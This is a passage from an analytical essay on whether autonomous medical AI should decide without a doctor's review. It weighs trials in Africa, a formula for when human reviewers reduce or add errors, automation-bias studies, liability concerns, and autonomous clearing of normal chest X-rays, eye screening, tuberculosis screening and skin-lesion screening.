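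Doctors who read the notes without meeting the patients rated the revised plans more highly than the on-site doctors did. Abaluck and colleagues gave academic physicians the original and revised plans for 59 patients, chosen mostly because the on-site doctors had seen a large difference between the two plans or serious harm in the original. The share of plans in which the academics found errors was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans, while the on-site doctors saw no significant improvement for the same patients. The disagreement seems to be mainly about people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended extra care. The academics had more training and may have been right to value that care, or the on-site doctors may have known from talking to the patients that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to work. So a regulator who sees only a review of written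 notes should not assume that patients got better care. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for Penda Health or OpenAI, found something similar in an earlier study of 39,849 visits in Nairobi. Doctors who read the notes found 13% fewer treatment errors with the AI, but the share of patients who said they weren't feeling better was 3.8% with it and 4.3% without, which is not a significant difference.

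The Nigerian health workers also barely separated good advice from bad. The AI suggested nearly four changes per patient, and 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's own. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of the ones they followed brought the plan closer, only slightly more than the 53% expected if they had picked at random. Having a human review the AI's suggestions therefore offered little protection here.

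But neither trial let the AI decide anything. In Kenya the officers kept full control, and in Nigeria the advice never reached a patient. If an AI had decided alone, no health worker could have rejected its advice, good or bad. It would also have needed another way to learn what the health worker had seen and felt during the examination. Even that information might not have been enough. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the Nigerian system the doctor's description of each patient, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the doctor's plan.

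AI has improved since these trials. The Microsoft system that outperformed generalist doctors on complex cases, described in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), is much newer than the GPT-4o used in Nairobi, so the trials are a poor guide to how accurate an AI could be today. They are more useful for understanding why an accurate answer may not make a patient healthier, a problem that a newer model doesn't automatically fix.

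In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) compared five AI models with doctors and nurses in Rwanda. They collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers, and both the models and the clinicians answered them. Experts scored about 500 sets of answers on 11 qualities. All five models scored higher than the clinicians, and the best, Gemini-2, outscored the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English, and one produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. An AI answer cost less than half a cent, while a doctor's cost $5.43.

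The evaluators seem to have preferred the models' longer, more structured answers to the clinicians' brief ones. A written question also contains only what the health worker chose to mention, and nobody checked whether the models' answers would have helped patients recover faster. Still, the Rwandan doctors are a high standard for comparison. They stood in for an advice service that didn't exist, so the health workers' real alternative to the models may have been no advice.

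Rutunda and colleagues also estimated the cost of having experts check the AI's answers. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the study paid its evaluators. Requiring a human to approve every answer could therefore cost far more than the AI, and Rwanda might not have enough qualified people to do it.

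### Is competent care always better than none?

The argument for autonomous AI in these places is that a patient with no doctor is better off with a competent machine, and that requiring a doctor's approval would leave her with neither. Governments already accept something like this for narrow tasks. A South African tuberculosis program that includes AI-assisted reading of chest X-rays had covered more than 450,000 people by late 2024, according to allAfrica's *Smarter Healthcare, Unequal Outcomes?* (2026). The argument is much harder to apply to general medicine, where the AI would need to be competent at far more than one test.

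Critics call it a double standard to give poor patients a machine when rich patients get a doctor. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) argues that access to human review should not be limited to well-resourced health systems. It describes X-ray software in Tanzania, AI screening for eye disease and tuberculosis in Zambia, and symptom-checking chatbots in Ghana. According to the paper, patients in all three countries had no formal way to have a human check the AI's result.

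The objection is weak if it is only about accuracy. A rule that allows an AI wherever it does better than the care people now get is the same rule everywhere, even though it will allow more uses of AI in Niger than in Norway. But a shortage of doctors doesn't excuse hiding from patients that a computer made the decision, or failing to count its mistakes. A health ministry that answers to the patients also has a far better claim to accept the risk than a foreign company that wants to try out a product it couldn't sell at home.

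Brown and Yamoah propose three safeguards for autonomous diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa. Patients should be told, in plain words and their own language, that a computer analyzed their data and that they can ask for a human. Patients or clinicians should be able to get a human review before anyone acts on the result. Patients should also get an explanation they can understand, and clinicians should get details such as how the system performed on local patients. The proposals are untested, and Brown and Yamoah want research on whether human review is feasible in clinics with few resources.

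Review on request is much more realistic than approval of every case. In the invented district, the doctors can see 200 people, so they couldn't examine all 900 of the AI's patients. If one patient in twenty asked for a review, the doctors could manage those 45 people. As with appeals, though, patients whom the AI has wrongly reassured won't ask.

A model that works well in general may also make mistakes in a particular place. Companies train most models largely on data from rich countries, where diseases, drugs and record-keeping are different. In the safety review at the Kenyan clinics, the AI flagged an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 meters. It also misread a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition" as female genital circumcision. Such mistakes were uncommon, and 99% of the advice matched local guidelines. This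 is reassuring for urban clinics with good electronic records, but much less so for a rural clinic with paper files and another language.

Referral is a bigger problem, because the best arrangement in the worked example relied on doctors to take the hardest 200 cases. If patients can't reach those doctors, the AI has to treat the hard cases itself or turn them away. If it treated them, it would get 100 right and 100 wrong, which does more good than harm only if *h* is smaller than *b*. That may well be false for serious illnesses. Referrals can also be very common. In the Nigerian study, health workers said they would normally have sent 77% of the patients to a doctor. That share may be unusually high, because the clinics had doctors on hand and the patients may have been sicker than those a health worker usually sees. But an AI that referred even half as many patients would overwhelm the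 doctors in most places that need it.

Finally, a government with a working AI may feel less pressure to train and hire doctors. Nobody seems to have measured this, but the WHO report shows how it could happen. The African Region has only 46% of the health workers it needs, yet about 943,000 trained health workers were unemployed in 2024. Much of the shortage is therefore a shortage of paid jobs, which an AI does not create. WHO estimates that closing the gap would require spending about $4 more per person per year.

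A ministry should therefore compare the AI with hiring people as well as with doing nothing. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomized trial by Okeke (2023) in which adding one doctor to a public clinic in Nigeria significantly improved both the quality of care and patients' health. The Kenyan trial found no clear improvement in patients' health from AI advice, although the advice cost only four cents a patient. At that price, the AI would take little money away from hiring doctors, so a ministry could pay for both. The danger is that a minister could use the AI as a reason to put off hiring. African health ministers have adopted a plan to educate, employ and retain at least three million more health workers by 2035, according to Down To Earth's *Africa adopts plan to add 3 million health workers by 2035*. A government that approves an autonomous AI because of a shortage could tie the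 approval to its share of that target, so that the exception doesn't become permanent.

### Shortages within rich countries

A patient's town may have no doctor, whatever the national average. The supply of doctors also varies among rich countries. OECD figures for 2021 range from 2.7 practicing doctors per 1,000 people in Mexico, which *Health at a Glance 2025* (2025) lists as an OECD member, to more than 5 in Norway and Austria. For the Americans without good insurance whom Wachter described, an AI might be the only alternative to the emergency room.

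The same calculation applies to these patients, but usually with different numbers. Someone in a rich country is more likely to face a long wait or a long drive than to have no prospect of seeing a doctor. In that case, a correct decision by the AI only gets them treated sooner. Suppose correct treatment does 10 units of good and a mistake does 5 units of harm. An AI that is right 80% of the time is clearly worth having if the alternative is no treatment, because the average gain is 7 units per patient. If the alternative is a doctor in three weeks, and being treated three weeks sooner does only 1 unit of good, the same AI does slightly more harm than good. That could change if the patient keeps her appointment and the doctor can still correct the mistake.

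Rich countries also have more ways to find a human doctor. A doctor in another city can take a difficult case by video or review a sample of the AI's decisions, so requiring human review adds cost and delay but rarely makes the service impossible. Rich countries can also recruit from abroad. The Portugal News (2025) reports that OECD health systems employ more than 830,000 foreign-born doctors. Some of that recruitment makes shortages worse elsewhere. Fifteen African countries lost nearly 200,000 nurses and 3,500 doctors in two years, largely to retirement and migration, according to Ghana News Agency's *Africa’s Health Workforce growing, but shortages, migration and unemployment threaten gains* (2026).

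Before a regulator in a rich country lets an AI decide alone because of a doctor shortage, it should ask for evidence of a particular shortage, such as no doctor within two hours' drive at night. A national waiting-list figure is too general, because it includes many people who could safely wait and others whom a doctor could see by video the next day.

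## Testing whether a human reviewer improves the decision

Rich countries can usually find a doctor to check an AI's decisions, if only by video. Whether her check makes the decisions more accurate depends on three quantities. The AI gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. The doctor corrects a share *c* of those errors, and she wrongly overturns a share *f* of the AI's correct answers. The errors that remain are the ones she missed plus the ones she added:

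error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps when the errors it removes, *ec*, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − *e*)*f*. This is true only if the AI's error rate, *e*, is above the break-even point of *f*/(*c* + *f*). For a reviewer who corrects 40% of the AI's errors and overturns 3% of its correct answers, the break-even point is 0.03/0.43, or about 7%. The table shows the effect of her review on 10,000 cases.

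| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Removed | Added | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 14.4% |
| 7% | 700 | 280 | 279 | 6.99% |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 5.85% |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 297 | 3.57% |

When the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the reviewer more than triples the errors. The break-even point is especially sensitive to *f*, the share of correct answers she overturns, because she reviews so many correct answers when the AI is accurate. If she overturned only 0.3% of them, she would improve any AI with an error rate above about 0.7%.

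The formula assumes that each case has a right answer and that there are only two options, such as renewing a prescription or refusing it. With fifty possible diagnoses, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another. The formula also treats *c* and *f* as fixed, which they probably aren't. As an AI improves, its remaining mistakes are likely to be the hard ones, and a reviewer who hasn't seen a mistake for weeks may stop looking for them. If *c* fell to 10% while *f* stayed at 3%, the break-even point would rise from 7% to 23%. But a reviewer who learns to trust the AI may also overturn fewer correct answers, which would lower the break-even point.

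Counting every error equally can give the wrong answer about whether review helps. At an AI error rate of 5%, the reviewer removes 200 errors and adds 285. Review is still well worth having if the 200 are dangerous renewals and the 285 are refusals that patients have to make a phone call about. It does more good than harm if a removed error is at least 1.43 times as harmful as an added one. When the AI is wrong 20% of the time, review lowers the error rate to 14.4% but can still leave patients worse off, for example if most of the 800 errors the reviewer removes are trivial and each of the 240 she adds does four times as much harm.

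### Experiments on people working with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence. It pools 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

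If people make better decisions with an AI than alone, that is little evidence that a human reviewer adds value. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that a person whose AI is more accurate than they are can improve simply by agreeing with it every time. In that case, they note, it is unclear why the person is involved, apart from legal and ethical reasons.

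The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which the AI was 73% accurate at two tasks. People who were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews lowered the accuracy to 69%, while people who were 81% accurate at identifying birds raised it to 90%. The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, so *c* and *f* must account for the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than an AI at a task are also bad at telling when it is wrong.

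These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and many of the participants were students or online workers, so they show little about how well a doctor would do with a 2026 model. Their finding about relative skill is more likely to hold. If it does, human reviewers will make decisions worse on more tasks as AI improves.

Research on clinicians supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analyzed 52 studies from clinical settings and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they had to reach their own judgment first, and junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. A broader review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*,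 covers 140 studies. Most report benefits for the teams, but usually on short-term measures of task performance rather than patient outcomes.

Evidence on language models in particular is still limited. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten studies, found in a search up to June 2025, that compared clinicians with and without a language model. Only two could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy. They suggest that clinicians with AI were right 1.59 times as often, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the result is compatible with either a large loss or a large gain in accuracy. Two studies of combined scores for diagnosis and treatment showed a gain of 4.9 percentage points, but Wang and colleagues calculate that a new study could find anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Documentation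 improved, but factual errors remained common, at roughly 26% to 36%. Clinicians with AI did not always do better than the AI alone in studies that tested both.

### AI alone against doctors

Much of the case for leaving the doctor out rests on a 2024 randomized trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some doctors used GPT-4, and the others had only their usual reference sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. epocrates, a medical reference service, puts GPT-4's median at 92% and says the cases were those of real patients. But the doctors saw only written summaries, and someone had already chosen what to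 include in them.

Google's conversational system AMIE took medical histories in text chats with actors playing patients, and specialist doctors rated it above primary care doctors on most measures of quality. The comparison included no real patients, and few doctors normally see patients by text chat.

Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator has to ask for information step by step. Several AI agents play a panel of doctors who question one another's conclusions, order tests and revise their list of possible diagnoses. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version reached 80% accuracy on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 20% for generalist doctors. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the doctors hadn't been allowed textbooks and other resources they would use at work.

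The version published in *Science* in October 2026 partly answers them. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), the doctors solved about 22% of the journal's cases without textbooks or the internet and 36.1% with them, while the orchestrator solved 83.2%. Access to these references therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap. The journal publishes cases because they are unusual, so Microsoft also tested 325 encounters from a database of emergency admissions. The orchestrator scored 80.3% on these and the doctors 46.8%, but the AI questioned a simulation built from real patients' records, not the patients themselves. Reuters reports that the next test will be in emergency waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where the tool will sort patients by urgency.

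A study using cases from the same hospital comes somewhat closer to practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how researchers gave an OpenAI reasoning model the cases of patients the emergency department had already treated, and graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. The model matched the doctors and often beat them. Because treatment was already over, the researchers could not learn whether the patients would have recovered sooner under the AI's care.

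All four comparisons show that *e* can be lower for an AI than for a doctor working alone. None had a doctor check the AI's finished answer, so they don't show what a review would have added. Doctors in the GPT-4 trial could ask the AI whatever they liked, or nothing. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced generative AI.

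OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark included a test closer to review, in which doctors tried to improve answers that OpenAI's models had written to health questions. The doctors improved the answers from the September 2024 models but not those from the April 2025 models. OpenAI set and scored the test itself, and the questions came from written conversations, but the result is what the formula predicts when *e* falls and the reviewers stay the same.

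### How often reviewers catch a wrong answer

Experiments on automation bias come closer to measuring *c*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
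|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is *c*, and *f* is 100% minus the middle column. On these figures, the inexperienced radiologists would improve an AI's decisions only if it were wrong more than half the time, and the very experienced ones only if it were wrong more than about 28% of the time. The real break-even points are probably lower, because mammogram grades have several steps and a radiologist who was one step away from the reference answer counted as wrong, which inflates *f*. The comparison between the groups is more useful. Liu and colleagues found that junior clinicians gain most from AI advice, but the inexperienced radiologists here were also the least able to reject bad advice. An agency that saves money by having its newest staff review decisions may therefore get very little protection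 from the AI's errors.

Other studies of clinicians found an effect in the same direction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly and wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been with no advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a randomized test with 20 trainee radiologists and invented breast-imaging cases. Trainees with more training were much less susceptible to the AI's influence, but the size of that difference is very uncertain because the study was so small.

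Reviewers can do much better than the radiologists did. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly diagnosed as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in only a quarter of cases, but 10% of the patients received drugs they didn't need.

Officials may defer to AI less than doctors do. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants, and found that people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed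 incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, and the cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. If caseworkers behave like this, the main danger in reviewing an accurate AI is a high *f*.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) gives more encouraging evidence from a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff used a computed risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could notice when a score didn't fit because they had other information about the family, including what the caller said, which a reviewer given only the AI's inputs would lack.

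### Who carries the responsibility

A reviewer who catches few of an AI tool's errors may still be blamed for the ones she misses. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialist who sees a harmless cyst during a thyroid ultrasound and an AI tool that flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she is liable for the delay if the AI is right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that requiring a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from the companies that build these systems to the doctors who use them, and relies on doctors to detect errors in software whose reasoning they can't inspect.

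The thyroid case also shows how liability could distort the review. Like extra paperwork, legal risk gives a doctor a reason to override the AI less often, whether it is right or wrong. She then overturns fewer correct decisions, which lowers *f*, but she also corrects fewer of the AI's errors, which lowers *c* and undermines the reason for having her there.

Legal scholars and engineers have also criticized the reliance on clinicians to oversee AI. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) observes that regulators and hospitals do some of the work to ensure an AI is safe, but leave much of it to the individual clinician, presuming that she knows the patient and the setting. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* (Lawton and colleagues) warns that her role could shrink to a "sense check" while the law still holds her accountable for the whole decision.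 *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026) calls such oversight symbolic, because time pressure and automation bias turn it into cursory approval.

Ben Green makes the broadest version of the argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He cites evidence that people usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice. Police assigned to oversee a system followed its incorrect advice, and judges' departures from risk scores tended to make decisions worse. Green argues that requiring human oversight also does harm, because it reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a bad algorithm it could not otherwise have defended. He would require the agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

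Defenders of review can reply that most of the experiments gave people little chance to do well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included any conditions with such feedback. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when participants got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's reasoning (*g* = 0.30), but did worse when they got explanations without feedback (*g* = −0.31).

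The positive figure is based on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. A lack of feedback is still a plausible reason why explanations so often fail to help, because a reviewer can't learn which explanations to distrust if she never finds out which answers were wrong. A benefits office could provide this feedback by telling its reviewers the result of every appeal, but a parole board will rarely know whether a refusal was right.

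Training and better working conditions may also help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues object in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* that early studies treated AI as a tool rather than an active collaborator. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work in which doctors gained more from AI after training in how to use it, or when they worked through the diagnosis with it. But its own simulated consultations showed signs that doctors relied on the AI too much. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that time pressure makes people accept more bad advice, while having to answer to others makes them accept less.

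This reply shows that *c* and *f* can change, so the failures in past experiments don't prove that review must fail. It doesn't show that an agency's own reviewers, with their current caseload and training, are above the break-even point.

### Measuring review on an agency's own cases

An agency could test whether human reviewers improve its decisions by taking a random sample of cases and recording the AI's answer, the reviewer's final decision, and the right answer according to experts who have seen neither. The reviewers should have their usual screens and few minutes per case, because a test that gave them an hour for each file wouldn't measure how well they review cases in normal work.

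In a test of 2,000 cases, for example, the experts might find that the AI got 100 wrong, and that the reviewers corrected 40 of those but overturned 57 of the 1,900 correct answers. Then *e* = 5%, *c* = 40% and *f* = 3%, and the review seems to do slightly more harm than good. But if review made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten. At the same rates, a test of 10,000 cases would give 200 corrections and 285 overturned correct answers, a gap that chance alone would almost never produce. The agency would need still more cases if a few reviewers made most of the changes, because the result would then mostly reflect those few people.

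If the agency just wants to know whether review helps, the experts need to judge only the 97 overrides, because review makes no difference to a case unless the reviewer changes the answer. If there are two possible answers and all errors matter equally, review helps exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. Here 40 of the 97 (41%) are right, so review doesn't help. The experts shouldn't know which answer came from the AI. They should also say how serious each mistake would have been, so that the agency can consider the seriousness of the errors as well as their number.

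The overrides don't include the 60 errors the reviewers missed, so to estimate *e* and *c*, the experts also have to check a random sample of the cases the reviewers left alone. If the AI is very accurate, that sample may contain hardly any errors, and the agency could add test files with planted mistakes. It should plant them sparingly, because reviewers who come across a mistake in every third file will be more suspicious than usual. Planting errors in live cases is dangerous unless someone is certain to remove them before the decision takes effect.

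Reviewers may also behave differently during a pilot than in full use. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who become more responsive to an algorithm's recommendations when they see them in a larger share of their cases. If the agency tests the AI on a tenth of its caseload and then uses it for every case, *c* and *f* could both fall. Giving a few reviewers the AI's output for all their cases would be safer than giving every reviewer the output for a few cases.

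The hardest part is establishing the right answer. In a benefits office, two officials can rework the claim separately, and a third can settle any disagreement. In a clinic, experts who see only the notes may be wrong. Academics and on-site doctors in the Nigerian study disagreed about the same patients, which suggests this risk. Later test results help where they exist. A parole board can at best check whether its reviewers applied the law correctly and got the facts right.

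The results of such a test also go out of date. When a supplier replaces the model, *e* changes, and reviewers may not have learned to spot the new model's mistakes. An agency that found review worthwhile before the change would have to repeat the test.

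## Letting the AI decide only some cases: medical tests

A hospital can let an AI decide the cases where its confidence is highest and refer the rest to a doctor. This arrangement has gone furthest in medical imaging, where the software scores every image and the hospital can measure how often a low score is wrong. Goodman and Morgan doubt whether an AI can detect when a case needs human help. That is less of a concern with X-rays, because the system refers every film that scores above a threshold people have chosen and tested, while a chatbot has to identify difficult cases itself.

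### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a system scores each chest X-ray from 0 to 100 for how abnormal it looks. The score doesn't have to be a true probability, as long as abnormal films mostly score higher than normal ones. The hospital collects several thousand past films, has experts determine which are abnormal, and decides what share of the abnormal ones it can tolerate missing. If it wants to send 99.5% of abnormal films to a radiologist, it sets the threshold at the score that only one abnormal film in 200 falls below. The AI reports films below the threshold as normal, and a radiologist reads all the others, including any that the software can't process. The hospital then checks the threshold on new films, because it tends to perform better on the films used to set it.

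If the hospital takes 10,000 X-rays and 6,000 are abnormal, the AI refers 5,970 of those and wrongly clears 30. Suppose it also clears 1,200 of the 4,000 normal X-rays. Radiologists would then have 8,770 to read instead of 10,000. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* describes a Dutch hospital where reading an X-ray takes three to four minutes. At that rate, the AI would save about 60 to 80 hours of reading, but one in 41 of the X-rays it cleared would be abnormal.

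A radiologist would also have missed some of those 30 films. Abnormal films with low scores probably show faint or ambiguous changes, so a radiologist who normally finds 95% of abnormalities may find a much smaller share of these. If she would have missed 18, using the AI adds only 12 missed films. The hospital can estimate how many radiologists would miss by adding cleared films, unmarked, to their ordinary lists and comparing their reports with the experts' answers.

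The 12 may also differ greatly in seriousness. Missing an old scar from a healed infection probably changes nothing, but missing an early lung cancer could be fatal. The hospital has to weigh that risk against what radiologists can do with the time saved. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report, and some of those will show cancers too.

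The same system would do much better in a screening program where only 500 of 10,000 films are abnormal. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would clear 2,850 normal films and two or three abnormal ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 cleared films would be abnormal. A regulator therefore needs to know how common abnormal films are among the patients, as well as how accurate the AI is.

### Chest X-rays cleared as normal

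Systems tested on real films have struck very different balances between safety and time saved. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies, including these four:

| Setting | Films | Abnormal films missed | Normal films cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) | 28% |
| Dutch hospitals | 1,670 | 18 of 225 (8.0%) | 60% |
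| Visa centers, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 749 of 19,632 (3.8%) | 73% |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 1,011 of 3,033 (33.3%) | Almost 100% |

The Indian system gave the right answer for 99.9% of films but missed a third of the abnormal ones. Its overall accuracy was high because only three films in 1,000 were abnormal.

In their review, Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical practice. The largest test they include under working conditions is their own Russian study, in which an AI cleared 55% of 575,549 films and missed only 290 abnormal ones. But in their figures, every film the AI referred counts as truly abnormal. That would mean 45% of people having preventive X-rays had something wrong, while the review gives the usual range as 1% to 20%. The study is therefore weak evidence of how many healthy people the AI would refer.

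The Danish study provides a little evidence about how serious the missed cases are. Its lead researcher, Louis Plesner, said his team could not find any film on which the AI had made a major mistake, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. This is encouraging, but it rests on only ten misses. Even if a quarter of all such misses were serious, a group of ten would include no serious ones about one time in 18.

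The Danish researchers tested ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit. It was the first system for reporting normal chest X-rays autonomously to receive a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports that Sectra, a medical imaging company, now owns Oxipit. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* offers hospitals a version that signs off normal X-rays without a radiologist.

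Some hospitals can't use such a system even though it is approved for sale. Nash and colleagues explain that UK rules on medical radiation require a human to sign each report, so AI can't report autonomously there. According to Oxipit, ChestLink could clear 15–20% of about 20,000 X-rays at 99.9% sensitivity in tests at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, but a physician still has to validate each result.

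*Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes a compromise at a clinic in Singapore. In a program begun in January 2025, a family doctor can act at once on a film the AI has marked normal, and a radiologist reports on it by the next day. Radiologists do no less work, but the patient gets an answer sooner, and the radiologist should catch any mistake within about a day.

It can be hard to say whether a chest X-ray is "normal". A change that is expected in an old man with chronic lung disease may be alarming in a young one. In a Finnish study of 9,579 films, radiologists' original reports called 4,451 normal, but a later consensus reading raised the number to 4,644, according to Oxipit's *ChestLink autonomous AI application clinical performance*. A normal film also doesn't mean the patient is well. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight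 loss, who may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows. An AI given only the film can't order a scan on the basis of the patient's smoking and symptoms.

### Eye and tuberculosis screening

Autonomous AI has a longer history in screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. Trained staff photograph the patient's eyes. The software then grades the disease and identifies who needs a specialist, without a doctor having to interpret the photographs first.

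In the trial that led to the authorization, 900 patients had their eyes screened in primary care offices. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and could grade 96.1% of cases. That sensitivity would be alarmingly low for clearing chest X-rays in a hospital, but many people with diabetes never get an eye examination, and a less sensitive test can find more disease if more people take it. If 100 patients have the disease and only 60 see a specialist who detects 95% of cases, she finds 57. An AI in the family doctor's office would find 87 if all 100 took the test. In a randomized trial of young people with diabetes, autonomous AI raised the share who completed screening to 100%. Regular screening also gives the system another chance to catch disease it missed.

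The FDA cleared a second system, EyeArt, in 2020. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) describe three pivotal studies of another system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Several of these researchers work for its maker. IDx-DR also has a CE mark (*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*). According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, IDx-DR's manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system and, unusually, accepts liability for it by contract.

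Results from use are promising, but they vary with how disease is defined. In a Dutch study described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. The same review describes a Spanish program with more than 42,000 patients, where a different AI improved family doctors' sensitivity. Used autonomously, that AI cut clinicians' workload to less than a quarter without missing any sight-threatening cases. However, *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* points out that most research on eye screening measures accuracy, not whether fewer patients go blind.

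WHO recommends software as an alternative to human readers of chest X-rays when screening or triaging people aged 15 or older for tuberculosis. Many places that need this screening have few doctors, let alone radiologists. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low. According to *Beyond overall accuracy*, WHO reported in 2025 that six products met its performance standards.

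Someone who gets a high score from the software still needs a laboratory test to confirm tuberculosis, as *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* explains, so a false alarm usually leads to an extra test rather than months of unnecessary treatment. Someone with a low score may get no further test, so the cases the software misses are hard to count. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* observes that many earlier studies tested the sputum of people without symptoms only if their X-rays suggested tuberculosis. Those studies couldn't detect infected people who had no symptoms and healthy-looking X-rays, so they may have overestimated the software's sensitivity.

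### Skin lesions in the UK

In England, family doctors send patients with a suspicious mole or sore for urgent assessment, but only about 6% of these patients have skin cancer. An AI called DERM, made by Skin Analytics, can examine close-up photographs of the mole or sore. If DERM labels it benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway with advice on what changes to watch for. Otherwise, a dermatologist reviews the case.

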